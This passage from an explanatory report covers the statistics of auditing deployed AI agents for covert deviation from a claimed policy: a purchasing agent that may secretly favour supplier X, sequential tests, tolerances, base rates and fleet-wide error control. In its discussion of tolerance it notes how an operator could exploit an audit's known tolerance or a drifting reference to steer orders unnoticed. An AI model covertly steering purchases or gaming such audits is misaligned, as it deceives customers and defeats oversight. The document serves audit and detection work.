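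Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes across 189 services over several months, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change. Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large gateway returned log probabilities, and the auditor has to trust the provider to report them correctly. The method also uses only the first token, so it can miss a change that affects only answer length.

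Both methods compare a service with its own past behaviour, so they cannot show that a change violated the claimed policy. They also use inputs very unlike a customer's. A different answer to the letter "x" is good evidence that the model or the equipment running it has changed, but to show that the purchasing agent now favours X, the auditor would still have to test it on orders for packaging.

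## What if the claimed policy is known only approximately?

The calculations so far have treated the claimed rate of 2% as exact. Suppose instead that the operator estimated it by running the documented model, prompt and settings on 1,000 test orders, of which 20 went to supplier X. The true rate for that set-up could easily be 2.5%. An agent that chooses X for 2.5% of orders would then be following its claimed policy, and the auditor's reference policy would be wrong.

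### Where the errors come from

A count of 20 in 1,000 runs is compatible with any true rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%, at 95% confidence. The operator would need about 75,000 runs to measure a rate of 2% to within 0.1 percentage points.

A claimed policy that names a model, a prompt and a temperature is still incomplete, because the same model can also behave differently on different software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, with a standard implementation, keeping the model weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware the same. One small reasoning model solved 78% of a set of school maths problems on the standard implementation but only 62% on an engine called Ollama, and the answers differed on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. This was the largest gap in their main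 experiments. Another model's scores on the same problems varied by less than 0.1 points across all the engines. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to the engines' default settings.

Rounding matters most when the auditor relies on a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the documentation specifies top-p sampling with *p* = 0.95, and the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. These add up to 0.95, so the auditor's copy removes the fourth token. If the sum comes to 0.9499 on the operator's hardware, the operator's system keeps the fourth token, and an honest agent can do something that the auditor's copy rules out. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) notes in a footnote that a corrected version of the company's sampling code may include slightly different tokens near this threshold. The auditor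 should treat a token as impossible only if it misses the cut-off by more than the two systems' calculations could plausibly differ.

The agent may also have information the auditor lacks, such as a discount X offered in a message missing from the log. And the operator may have updated the agent since the auditor copied it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. The service that gives developers direct access to the underlying models did not change. An auditor who built her reference from that service, or from the agent as it was in February, would have tested against the wrong policy.

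### Long logs convict honest agents

If the true rate is 2.5%, the auditor's bets against the agent are no longer fair. She receives 2.5 units when the agent chooses X and 0.969 otherwise, so she gains about 0.8% per order on average, even though the agent is honest.

The effect on the SPRT follows from a small trick. The likelihood ratio is no longer a fair bet, but the ratio raised to some power *h* is. Solving 0.025 × 2.5^*h* + 0.975 × 0.969^*h* = 1 gives *h* ≈ 0.57. On this new scale, the upper limit of 950 becomes about 49, and the lower limit of 0.05 becomes about 0.18. A fair bet has an expected value of 1 when the test ends, so if *P* is the probability of an accusation,

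49*P* + 0.18(1 − *P*) = 1,

which gives *P* ≈ 1.7%. The false-accusation rate has risen from 0.1% to about 1.7%, or one honest agent in 60. (Both figures ignore overshoot, which makes them somewhat lower.)

Larger errors in the reference cause many more false accusations. If honest agents choose X 3% of the time, the SPRT accuses up to 14% of them. Above about 3.3%, the evidence drifts towards accusation, because the honest agent's behaviour is then closer in KL divergence to the 5% rival than to the 2% reference. At 4%, the test accuses about three quarters of honest agents.

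The SPRT stops early and clears most agents with a rate of 2.5%. But a test that looks for any departure from 2% becomes more likely, as the log grows, to wrongly accuse an agent whose rate is only slightly different. The table shows what happens if the auditor fixes the number of orders in advance and accuses an agent when it buys from X more often than 99.9% of agents with a rate of exactly 2% would.

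| Orders in the log | Chance of accusing an honest agent whose rate is 2.5% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2% |
| 10,000 | about 60% |
| 20,000 | about 95% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% |

Given a long enough log, the tests of power one also accuse this agent. An auditor who bet on exactly 2.5% would typically reach 1,000 units after about 11,700 orders. The accusation is mathematically correct, because the agent's rate isn't 2%.

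If sampling error is the only problem, the auditor can account for it by treating the reference as a sample too. Suppose 500 of 20,000 logged orders went to X, compared with 20 of the 1,000 test orders. The two rates differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, so there is hardly any evidence that the underlying rates differ. But comparing two samples does not help if the test orders ran on different software or without the agent's private messages.

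### Building in a tolerance

Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a probability distribution is known precisely. An auditor can instead test whether the agent is within a stated distance of the claimed policy. For example, she could treat any rate of purchases from supplier X up to 3% as honest. She then compares the 5% rival with the closest honest policy, whose rate is 3%. A purchase from X now multiplies her evidence by 0.05/0.03 ≈ 1.67 instead of 2.5, and any other purchase multiplies it by 0.95/0.97 ≈ 0.98. The average multiplier is 1 if the agent's true rate is 3% and less than 1 if the rate is lower, so the bound on false accusations holds for every agent within the tolerance.

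With a wider tolerance, she needs more orders and has to ignore more steering. The second column below is the minimum average number of orders needed to catch an agent with a rate of 5%, with an α of 0.1% and a β of 5%. The last column assumes that an honest agent's true rate is 2%.

| Highest rate treated as honest | Minimum average orders | Extra orders per 10,000 that X can gain within the tolerance |
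|---|---|---|
| 2% | 390 | 0 |
| 2.2% | 470 | 20 |
| 2.5% | 640 | 50 |
| 3% | 1,100 | 100 |
| 4% | 5,300 | 200 |

A better reference is often cheaper than a longer log. With an α of 0.1%, a 95% confidence interval for the honest rate is too weak a basis for the tolerance. An interval whose upper end is too low only one time in 2,000 extends to about 3.9% after 1,000 test runs, so the auditor would need more than 4,000 orders. After 75,000 runs that again gave a rate of 2%, it would extend to about 2.2%, and 470 orders could be enough. (She has to add the one-in-2,000 chance that the interval is wrong to her false-accusation rate.)

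The betting method in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which compares a model with a baseline, includes a tolerance ε directly. For each prompt, a neural network φ converts the behaviour scores of the two models' answers into numbers between −1/2 and 1/2, and the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(baseline's score) − φ(suspect's score)) / e^ε.

The distance between the models is the largest average difference that any permitted network could detect. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator is at most 1 + ε on average. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the auditor cannot expect to make money from a model within the tolerance.

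The first experiments used no tolerance. The researchers removed safety training in stages from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral), saving ten altered versions of each. With an α of 5% and toxicity as the behaviour measured, the test detected even the versions closest to the originals almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When the researchers compared each original with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

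To choose a tolerance, they measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. With this tolerance, the test still caught all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance from the original, detection became rarer, as it should. For one version, the test gave a positive result in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that supposedly covered the true distance. This may be chance, since a real false-positive rate of 5% would produce three or more positives in 24 runs about 12% of the time. The estimate of the distance may also have been slightly off.

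This way of choosing ε assumes that a change in sampling settings is harmless. If the operator promised a temperature of 0.7, using a different temperature is a deviation, and a tolerance chosen this way will hide it. The test also averages over prompts, so it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears.

### Clipping extreme ratios

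A reference may be nearly right about common actions and badly wrong about rare ones. In the earlier example, every diverted order came with a kind of delivery note that the claimed policy writes once in 100,000 orders. A single note therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, which was enough for an accusation. But a few thousand test runs can't confirm a probability of one in 100,000. If honest agents write such notes once in 1,000 orders, the auditor will accuse most of them before long.

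In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber analysed this problem by supposing that an honest agent follows the reference most of the time but may do anything in a small fraction ε of cases. He allowed the same deviations from the rival policy. He proved that the test with the best worst-case performance is the usual likelihood ratio test with each ratio clipped, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. The range depends on ε.

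Suppose the auditor sets ε at one order in 1,000. An honest agent might then write the note in about 0.1% of orders, while an agent that diverts 3.1% of its orders writes it in about 3.1%. The ratio for a note is therefore at most about 31, so an accusation takes at least three notes. The average wait rises from 33 orders to at least 90, which is acceptable because an operator's reputation shouldn't depend on one odd document. Clipping also keeps the ratio finite for actions that have zero probability under the reference. Without it, a rounding error could be enough to accuse the agent.

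When the auditor records only whether the agent chose X, clipping is equivalent to a tolerance. With ε at 0.5%, an honest agent's rate could be as high as 2.49%, and the ratio for a purchase from X falls from 2.5 to about 2.0.

### The cost of tolerance when there are many possible actions

With only two possible outcomes, the auditor can allow a small tolerance without needing too many more samples. Tolerance can require far more samples in *identity testing*, where the auditor tests the full detail of each order (supplier, product, quantity and so on) without specifying an alternative policy. In the basic version, the auditor has samples from an unknown distribution over *n* possible actions and tests whether it equals a known reference or differs from it by at least a given distance, usually the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

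When the claimed policy is known exactly, testing it can take surprisingly few samples. Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, studies a reference policy that makes all *n* actions equally likely. Repeated actions are then as rare as they can be, and any departure from the reference makes them more common. By counting repeats, the auditor can detect a distance of ε with roughly √*n*/ε² samples, and no test can do so with substantially fewer. With 10,000 possible actions, the number of samples needed for a fixed ε is proportional to √*n* = 100, so the auditor never sees most of the actions.

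Counting repeats no longer works if she has to tolerate small differences, because a small deviation can produce more repeats than a large one. Suppose that one of the 10,000 actions gains five percentage points of probability at the expense of all the others, which is a distance of about 0.1. The excess of repeats is then about 100 times as large as it would be if half the actions became 50% more likely and the other half 50% less likely, which is a distance of 0.5.

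*The Power of Linear Estimators* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) shows how to estimate the distance itself to within ε with about *n*/(ε² log *n*) samples. For a fixed ε, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of samples is then proportional to *n*/log *n* instead of √*n*, which is about 1,100 instead of 100 for 10,000 actions, and about 72,000 instead of 1,000 for a million.

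Canonne and colleagues fill in the cases between these extremes. If the auditor wants to accept distances up to ε₁ and reject distances of at least ε₂, the number of samples is roughly

√*n*/ε₂² + (*n*/log *n*) × max(*r*, *r*²), where *r* = ε₁/ε₂².

The first term is the number of observations needed for exact testing, and the second is the number added by allowing a tolerance. With 10,000 actions and an ε₂ of 0.5, the first term is 400. The second is about 43 for a tolerance of 0.01, 430 for 0.1 and 1,100 for 0.25. A very small tolerance therefore adds few observations, while a tolerance of half the distance to be detected adds far more than the exact test needs. The formula leaves out constant factors and is exact only up to a factor of log *n*, so these figures are useful for comparing tolerances but not for deciding how many observations to collect. The auditor has good reason to reduce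 *n* by grouping actions into a few categories that fit her suspicion, as long as she does so before reading the log.

### Calibrating on honest deployments

The auditor can ask how much honest operators differ from one another instead of choosing a distance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) took a first step toward this in *Model Equality Testing*. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, comparing samples of each service's text with text from the published weights. They accepted the weights at either full precision or rounded to 16 bits, so they flagged a service only if its text differed significantly from the text of both versions. An honest service matches one of the two versions and fails the comparison with that version with probability at most α, so the false alarm rate is also at most α.

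They flagged 11 of the 31 services. One company's version of a Llama model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But a flag did not identify the cause. Providers might have compressed the weights further, added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that could change the text.

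Later work has made it less clear how many of these flags would justify an accusation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to various commercial services running two small open models, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies. Cai, Shi and colleagues also argue that software differences can mislead the test of Gao and colleagues, citing large distances at a reputable provider. This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the 2024 data, in which that provider passed every test. Better evidence for the same concern comes from Pape and colleagues, who measured large differences between engines under controlled conditions.

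*API-TAIL* widens the null hypothesis to 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, cut-offs, levels of compression, default system prompts and penalties for repetition. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each reply and calculates how far the reply's surprise exceeds its expected value, in standard deviations.
2. She finds the temperature at which these scores balance out around zero. This removes any shift that affects all the replies together.
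3. She counts the replies that still score above 3, which may have come from another model.
4. She simulates honest audits under every configuration and sets a threshold that at most 5% of audits exceed, even under the least favourable one. In the main set-ups, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

The choice of configurations strongly affects how often the test flags honest services. When the researchers left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits in one set-up, because that service applies such a penalty. With the penalties included, no ordinary honest service in that set-up was flagged in more than 3.5% of audits. IRIS had a similar problem with one pair of models. Protecting honest services also made the older tests less powerful. When calibrated on the same configurations, adapted versions of the tests by Gao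 and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues never detected a provider that replaced 10% of 200 replies.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as legitimate, and she can't settle that with statistics. One service openly documents that it adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. These flags are false alarms if the service claimed only to run a certain model, but correct if it claimed to pass on the customer's prompt unchanged.

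The evidence from honest services is also weaker than the number of simulated audits suggests, because the audits covered only 26 ordinary services. The test met its target of at most 10% false alarms on all 26. Even if these were a random sample of honest services, that result would be compatible with the test exceeding its target on about one in ten others. That may be good enough for raising a suspicion, but an accusation with an α of 0.1% needs much stronger evidence.

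### What a tolerance hides

The serving faults in Anthropic's September 2025 account show how a small deviation can go unnoticed and then grow. One fault produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier, another caused the missing high-probability tokens, and a third sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The third fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

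Even if a completely different policy had answered every misdirected request, the overall policy would have changed by only 0.8% in the first weeks. An auditor who allowed 1% of requests to go wrong would have had no grounds for an accusation until late August. Some customers were still badly affected, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. The company's own evaluations also missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. An auditor can limit such damage by applying the tolerance separately to each customer or type of order, although this leaves less data for each group.

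These faults were accidents, but an operator who knows the tolerance can exploit it. If the auditor accepts any rate up to 3%, the operator can send about 1% of all orders straight to X for as long as it likes. Temperature alignment creates a similar gap. *API-TAIL* will not flag an operator who promises one temperature and uses another for every request, because the method is built to ignore such shifts. The auditor also should not keep updating her reference from the suspect's recent orders, because an operator could then raise X's share a little each month, and each new level would become the standard for the next.

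The auditor should therefore fix the tolerance before she reads the log, base it on measured errors in the reference, and publish it with her verdict. If she clears an agent after allowing rates up to 3%, customers who care about a rate of 2.8% will know that she did not test for it.

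## How likely is it that an accused agent really deviated?

Suppose the auditor has an accurate copy of the claimed policy and her SPRT has ended in an accusation. The test accuses only about 0.1% of honest agents, but her readers want to know how likely it is that this accused agent is honest. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a guide to investigating suspected medical murders, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out that the probability that someone who grew up in Peru speaks Spanish is not the probability that a Spanish speaker grew up in Peru.

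### Bayes' rule in odds form

To get from one probability to the other, the auditor needs the *base rate*, the share of comparable agents that deviate, before she considers the evidence about this one. To keep things simple, suppose that every agent either follows its claimed policy or chooses supplier X 5% of the time. She can calculate the probability that an agent deviates *and* produces certain evidence in two ways, so

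P(evidence) × P(deviates | evidence) = P(deviates) × P(evidence | deviates),

where the bar means "given". The same equation holds with "honest" in place of "deviates". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(evidence) and leaves *Bayes' rule* in odds form:

P(deviates | evidence) / P(honest | evidence) = [P(evidence | deviates) / P(evidence | honest)] × [P(deviates) / P(honest)],

or, in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

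The test accuses 95% of deviating agents and 0.1% of honest ones, so an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 950. If 1% of comparable agents deviate, the prior odds of deviation are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 950 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If only one agent in 1,000 deviates, the posterior odds are 950 to 999, a probability of about 49%.

In both cases, the auditor could truthfully write that there was "only a 0.1% chance of this if the agent were honest", and many readers would conclude that she was 99.9% sure the agent had deviated. In the second case, they would be badly wrong. Among 100,000 such agents, 100 deviate. The test flags about 95 of them, but also about 100 of the 99,900 honest agents, so only about half of the flagged agents deviated.

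The same words could describe even weaker evidence. In the fixed test of 763 orders, a record of 29 purchases from X only just leads to an accusation, and its likelihood ratio is 43. The table shows the probability of deviation for that record, for a likelihood ratio of 950, and for much stronger evidence.

| Base rate | Ratio of 43 | Ratio of 950 | Ratio of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |
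| 1 in 100 | 30% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 9% | 91% |

More orders can make up for a low base rate. If deviation is ten times rarer, the auditor needs a likelihood ratio about ten times as large to be equally sure, which takes about 140 more orders on average from an agent that chooses X 5% of the time.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and its opposite

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to treat the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent as the probability that they are innocent. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe an experienced prosecutor who did this. He reasoned that if 10% of people had the culprit's blood type, a suspect who shared it was 90% likely to be guilty. By the same logic, if all lawyers own a briefcase and only one person in ten does, a man with a briefcase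 is 90% likely to be a lawyer. If the other evidence put the probability of the suspect's guilt at 20%, the matching blood type would raise it to 71%.

The opposite mistake, the *defence attorney's fallacy*, is to dismiss a match as meaningless because many other people would also match. If 1% of people have the blood type, about 10,000 people in a city of a million have it. But hardly any of them are suspects, and the match rules out 99% of the innocent people who might otherwise have been. An operator would make this mistake by dismissing an accusation because the test also accuses about 100 honest agents in every 100,000, even though the accusation raises the probability of deviation from 0.1% to 49%.

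Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a description of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's mask. Half of them read that there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent. The others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 16 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy predicts, and six gave the match no weight. In the second group, three students answered 98% and 12 gave the match no weight. The wording clearly affected the answers, though an answer of 98% is only indirect evidence of how a student reasoned. Overall, the students gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule requires. An auditor can guard against giving a test result too much or too little weight by stating how many deviating agents and how many honest ones the test would lead her to accuse.

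### Sally Clark

In 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of a cot death (a sudden infant death with no known cause) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the trial judge warned the jury that courts do not convict people on statistics. The appeal judges quashed the convictions mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that the younger boy might have died of an infection. They said the statistics would probably have been a sufficient reason too.

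The figure involved two errors. Squaring is valid only if a first cot death leaves the risk to the next child unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that nobody had shown this, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make some families more vulnerable. Plus magazine reports an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill that a second cot death is 10 to 22 times as likely as a first, which puts the chance of a double cot death at about 1 in 130,000.

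Specialists have disagreed about whether one sudden infant death in a family raises the risk of another. In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, the philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007) cites several who found little or no extra risk, and considers more than a fourfold increase very unlikely. A fourfold increase would still put the chance of two such deaths in one family at about 1 in 18 million. Later data count against treating the deaths as independent. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a study in which the rate of sudden unexpected death after one such death in the family was over ten times the national rate for unexplained infant deaths. The comparison is imperfect because two of the 26 first deaths were murders or probable murders.

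Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, although some newspapers presented it that way. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for her appeal, the statistician Philip Dawid explains that two murders in one family are also extremely rare. Treating the murder rate the way Meadow treated the cot death rate gives about 1 in 2 billion, which would "prove" that nobody murdered the boys. The two explanations have to be compared. Dawid supposes, purely for illustration, that double cot deaths happen in 1 in 5 million families and double murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families, there would be 30 double cot deaths and 10 double murders, so the probability of murder would be 10 in 40, or 25%. If the medical findings were five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds of murder would rise to 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5%.

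Dawid invented these rates, and the real ones are hard to establish. Sesardic argues that official records count some murders as cot deaths, and that a parent who has killed one baby undetected is a serious danger to the next. On one set of his assumptions, double murder is 25 times as likely as double cot death before considering the medical evidence. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* describes a follow-up of bereaved families that found 18 double cot deaths and two probable double murders, or odds of 9 to 1 in favor of cot death. Sesardic suspects that such studies miss murders, partly because the families volunteered. If the medical evidence favors murder by a factor of five, as in Dawid's illustration, the probability of murder would be about 99% with Sesardic's odds and 36% with the study's.

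### Lucia de Berk

In 2003, a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for killing patients. A statistician had calculated a 1 in 342 million probability that so many deaths and resuscitations would fall in her shifts by chance. The calculation assumed that incidents were equally likely in every shift on a ward, but Green and colleagues note that patients die more often in the morning, when more nurses are on duty.

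The calculation used against the nurse Lucia de Berk multiplied the p-values from three wards and treated the product as a p-value. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) shows that this method would give a nurse with an ordinary record on each of 100 wards a result of about 1 in 10^30. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010) uses a different model and arrives at 1 in 49 for de Berk's own record.

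Transposing the two probabilities was a further error. The court's written judgment is ambiguous, but Meester and colleagues, two of whom were witnesses for the defence, report that the appeal judges confused the probabilities while questioning them. Those judges later wrote that statistics had played no part in their verdict. But *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) notes that several medical experts had called incidents suspicious explicitly because de Berk was there, so the medical evidence was not fully independent of the statistics. A court acquitted her in 2010.

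Chance and crime also seemed to be the only possible explanations in both cases. Green and colleagues describe a rise in deaths on an English ward for newborns that made staff suspect a crime, until a doctor realised that it began on the day the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula. An honest agent can similarly be accused because the auditor's reference policy is faulty. Suppose the reference is wrong for one honest agent in 100, whose true rate is 4%. The SPRT accuses about three quarters of such agents, which raises the overall false-accusation rate to about 0.85% and reduces the likelihood ratio of an accusation from 950 to about 110. With a base rate of 1%, the probability of deviation falls from 91% to about 53%.

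### Where a base rate for agents could come from

*Past audits* are the obvious source, but the share of agents accused is not the share that deviated. Suppose the same test has accused 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen agents. About ten of those accusations would be false, leaving about 20 correct ones. Since the test catches 95% of deviating agents, about 21 of the 10,000 deviated, a base rate of 0.21%. In general,

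base rate = (share accused − α) / (1 − β − α).

This estimate misses subtle deviations. For example, the SPRT accuses at most 14% of agents that choose X 3% of the time. The audited agents also have to be chosen at random, because agents that somebody complained about probably deviate more often than others.

The *operator's incentives* can change the base rate too. Suppose 40% of deviating operators have a commission deal with a supplier, but only 2% of honest ones do. Proof of such a deal has a likelihood ratio of 20. It would raise a base rate of one in 1,000 to about 2%, and an accusation by the test would raise that to about 95%. The auditor may multiply the two ratios only if the deal and the log are separate pieces of evidence. If she relied on a rumour of a commission that started because somebody noticed all the purchases from X, she would be counting those purchases twice, much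 as the investigators did with de Berk's presence.

Agents that share a model version and a system prompt tend to deviate together, because one hidden line in the prompt affects every copy. If 1,000 audited agents run on only four versions, the audits may provide little more information about the base rate than four independent cases would. If the auditor proves that one copy deviated, the probability that the next copy deviated could rise from one in 1,000 to nearly 1, unless the cause lay in a single customer's settings. Dawid makes the same point about siblings, who may share a hidden vulnerability. The auditor also cannot multiply the results of two audits that relied on the same faulty reference, because both would be wrong.

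### Which agents are comparable?

Every agent belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group to use. This is the *reference-class problem*. The auditor could compare the accused agent with all purchasing agents, with those whose operators take commissions, or with this operator's other agents. If the base rate were 0.1% in the first group and 2% in the second, the same accusation would imply a 49% probability of deviation using the first group and 95% using the second. The third group might contain only three agents, too few to give a useful rate.

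Dawid recommends using the rate for a group that matches everything known about the case as closely as possible, but a narrower group usually provides less data. He roughly reconstructed the study Meadow used and found that the cot-death rate for families like Clark's could plausibly have been between 0.04 and 0.32 per 1,000 births. Comparisons are also misleading if the two rates come from different groups. Sesardic criticises calculations that compare cot deaths in low-risk families with murders in the whole population.

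An audit that tested a different promise may be useless for estimating how often agents deviate from this one. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 services for serving text that differed from the published model's. With a base rate of 11 in 31, an accusation by the SPRT would be 99.8% likely to be correct, but how often services compress model weights is weak evidence of how many operators take commissions.

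### Leaving the prior to the judge

An operator could object that its agent should be judged only on its own orders. Two agents with identical logs can get different probabilities of deviation because one belongs to a group with a worse record. Whether base rates can ever justify blame is a moral question for a later section, but an auditor cannot avoid the issue by leaving the base rate out. If she turns a likelihood ratio of 950 directly into a 99.9% probability of deviation, she has assumed that half of all comparable agents deviate. That assumption is far harsher on the operator than any realistic base rate.

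She can instead report only the likelihood ratio and let the judge, or whoever else decides, supply the prior odds. The ratio depends on this agent's log and the two policies, not on other operators' conduct. The judge may also know things that the auditor doesn't. This addresses the operator's objection, but the judge may be no better than the auditor at choosing prior odds. The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to choose them in de Berk's case. He started from a probability of guilt of 1 in 100,000, assigned likelihood ratios to four pieces of evidence and arrived at about 90%. If he had started from one in a million, the same ratios would have given 47%. Meester and colleagues thought his numbers could hardly be justified, and asked how a defendant could reasonably contest a judge's subjective prior.

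The likelihood ratio also depends on the analyst's choices. For the hospital where de Berk had worked earlier, Meester and colleagues get a ratio of about 91 if they estimate the normal rate of incidents from the other nurses' shifts, and about 25 if they include de Berk's shifts too. The auditor has less freedom because the operator has set the claimed rate, but she still chooses the rival rate. After 30 purchases from X in 600 orders, the ratio is 17,450 if the rival rate is 5% and 264 if it is 8%.

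The accuser should name the rival and report the base rate of deviation at which the evidence would leave the judge undecided. For a likelihood ratio of 950, that is one deviating agent in 951. A judge who believes deviation is rarer than that should think the accused agent is probably honest.

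## How should accusations be controlled across thousands of agents?

A false-accusation rate of 0.1% protects a single honest agent well, but an auditor who tests 10,000 honest agents will accuse ten of them on average. If their logs are independent, the chance that she accuses at least one is over 99.99%.

The auditor also tests each agent many times. If she checks five metrics, such as the supplier, the price and the delivery time, and starts a new test of each every month, she runs 60 tests per agent each year. Across the fleet, that is 600,000 tests and about 600 false alarms. Patterns she notices only while reading the logs add further tests, which are hard to count.

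### Protecting every honest agent at once

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of accusing at least one honest agent. *Bonferroni's correction* limits it by dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise rate at or below 5% for 10,000 agents, the auditor tests each one with an α of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The correction works however the agents' results depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

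The correction raises the upper limit of the SPRT from 950 to 190,000, but the number of orders needed grows only with the logarithm of the fleet size, because evidence accumulates by multiplication. Catching an agent that chooses supplier X 5% of the time takes about 700 orders on average instead of 390, and would take about 970 in a fleet of a million. Testing an honest agent still takes about 245 orders, because the limit for clearing it stays almost the same.

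If the auditor cannot collect more than the 763 orders in the fixed test, the correction raises the number of purchases needed for an accusation from 29 to 36 and lowers power from 95% to about 66%.

### Limiting the share of false accusations

An auditor who finds this loss too great can instead control the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of honest agents among those she accuses, counted as zero when she accuses none. If 100 of the 10,000 agents deviate, the uncorrected test accuses about 95 of them and ten honest agents, so about 9% of its accusations are false. If none deviate, every accusation is false. The auditor has to meet an FDR target of 5% in both cases without knowing which one she is in.

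The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. It works as follows:

1. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of the *K* agents and sorts them from smallest to largest.
2. She compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/*K*, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/*K*, and so on.
3. She finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. She accuses that agent and every agent above it in the list.

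The table shows ten agents with 600 comparable orders each. The last two columns belong to a different method, explained below.

| Agent | Orders to X | p-value | Limit for p-value | Likelihood ratio (5% against 2%) | Limit for ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 394 | 200 |
| B | 23 | 0.0028 | 0.010 | 23 | 100 |
| C | 21 | 0.0108 | 0.015 | 3.5 | 67 |
| D | 20 | 0.0202 | 0.020 | 1.3 | 50 |
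| E | 20 | 0.0202 | 0.025 | 1.3 | 40 |
| F | 19 | 0.0359 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 33 |
| G | 14 | 0.32 | 0.035 | under 0.01 | 29 |
| H | 12 | 0.54 | 0.040 | under 0.01 | 25 |
| I | 11 | 0.65 | 0.045 | under 0.01 | 22 |
| J | 9 | 0.85 | 0.050 | under 0.01 | 20 |

Agent E is the last to meet its limit, so the auditor accuses A to E. This includes D, which narrowly misses its limit. Accusing D is sensible because its record is identical to E's. She would accuse only A and B under Bonferroni's correction, and A to F under an uncorrected test at 5%.

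The operators of D and E have good reason to complain. Their agents' orders are only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 2%, and less than 10 times as likely even at the best-fitting rate, 3.3%. The auditor would not have accused D or E if A, B and C had ordinary records. There is some logic in letting other agents' records matter, since several clear deviations suggest that deviation is common in the fleet. But the FDR is an average over everyone accused, and the agents near the bottom of the list are more likely to be honest than those at the top.

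To keep the FDR below the target, the method also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. If they aren't, the FDR can be up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K* times the target, which is 9.8 times for 10,000 agents. The usual remedy is to divide the target by this factor, so an auditor of 10,000 agents who wants an FDR of 5% has to aim for about 0.5%.

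### The same idea with e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, remove the assumption by replacing p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is the value of an e-process, such as a likelihood ratio or the auditor's betting wealth, at the moment she stops. In their method, *e-BH*, she sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and accuses the longest list of *S* agents whose e-values are all at least

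*K*/(0.05 × *S*).

In the table, this means accusing only A. In a fleet of 10,000 agents with 95 accusations, each accused agent needs an e-value of about 2,100. Bonferroni's correction would require an e-value of 200,000. An agent that chooses X 5% of the time takes about 470 orders on average to reach 2,100 and about 750 to reach 200,000.

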